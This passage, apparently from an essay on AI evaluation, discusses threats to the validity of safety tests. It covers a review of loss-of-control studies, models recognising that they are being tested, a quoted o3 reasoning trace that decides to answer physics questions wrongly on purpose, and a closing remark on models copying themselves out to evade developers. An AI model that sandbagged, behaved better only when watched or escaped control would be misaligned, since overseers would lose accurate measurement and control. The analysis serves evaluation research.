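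Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat an AI system's awareness of being tested as a risk to external validity. They reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies, such as deception and self-preservation, that could lead developers to lose control of an AI system. Three of the researchers rated how far each study's findings would generalize, considering among other things whether awareness of the test might have affected the results. Of the 25 ratings (some studies covered several properties), 24 were "proceed with caution", one was "insufficient" and none was "reasonable". These ratings are a serious warning about the field, but they are too similar to help much in telling better studies from worse ones.

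It is less clear whether models know when someone is testing them. Six of the ratings concerned situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and the evidence was mixed. Uuk and colleagues judged one positive study insufficient, partly because a model might recognize a public benchmark from its training data without understanding its own situation. The study they rated highest found that models failed at situational awareness tasks. All of this evidence is about models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it can't answer the question for current models.

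If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, the results overstate how well it behaves outside the test. The threat to external validity is much the same whether the model remembers the benchmark or has worked out what the researchers are doing.

A model may also underperform on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that mentions a possible penalty for doing too well on physics questions and concludes that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". They call this a threat to internal validity because the score understates what the model can do. Uuk and colleagues put awareness under external validity because their concern is how models behave outside the test. These classifications are compatible because the first concerns a model's ability and the second its behavior.

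### How much of this is distribution shift

A benchmark score and a result in real use can differ even if the cases are the same. Let $f$ be the system as the benchmark ran it and $g$ the same model as a company runs it. Let $\ell$ be the benchmark's way of scoring errors and $m$ the company's. The difference in error then has three parts:

$$R_Q^{m}(g)-R_P^{\ell}(f)=\big(R_P^{\ell}(g)-R_P^{\ell}(f)\big)+\big(R_P^{m}(g)-R_P^{\ell}(g)\big)+\big(R_Q^{m}(g)-R_P^{m}(g)\big)$$

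| Part | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $R_P^{\ell}(g)-R_P^{\ell}(f)$ | The setup around the model | The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 |
| $R_P^{m}(g)-R_P^{\ell}(g)$ | The standard for a good answer | Maintainers instead of automated tests |
| $R_Q^{m}(g)-R_P^{m}(g)$ | The cases | Customers who push harder for a refund |

Only the last part is distribution shift as Zhao and others define it. The maintainers judged solutions to the benchmark's own problems, so METR's gap would exist even if every future problem came from the same source. More varied test problems wouldn't close it, though a better grader might.

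The ARC-AGI-3 gap is harder to classify. Both harnesses use the same puzzles, but the standard harness drops the earlier reasoning, so the model receives different text. Someone could call that a shift in the model's inputs. Whether those inputs are unusual for the model depends on how OpenAI trained it, which isn't public.

Awareness of testing fits the definition of covariate shift, because test inputs contain signs of a test and inputs in use mostly don't, while the right way to behave stays the same. But the usual remedies don't work well on it. When a model fails at a new hospital, researchers can test it on cases collected there. When a model can recognize tests, any case that researchers put into a test may acquire the signs of one. Cai and colleagues' method needs inputs that occur in both testing and use, and there would be none if a model could always tell the two apart.

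The remaining options are to make tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or to watch what it does in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues recommend both, but they doubt that either is sufficient for the most dangerous abilities. A fully realistic test of whether a model would copy itself to outside computers and evade its developers would have to give it a real chance to do so.
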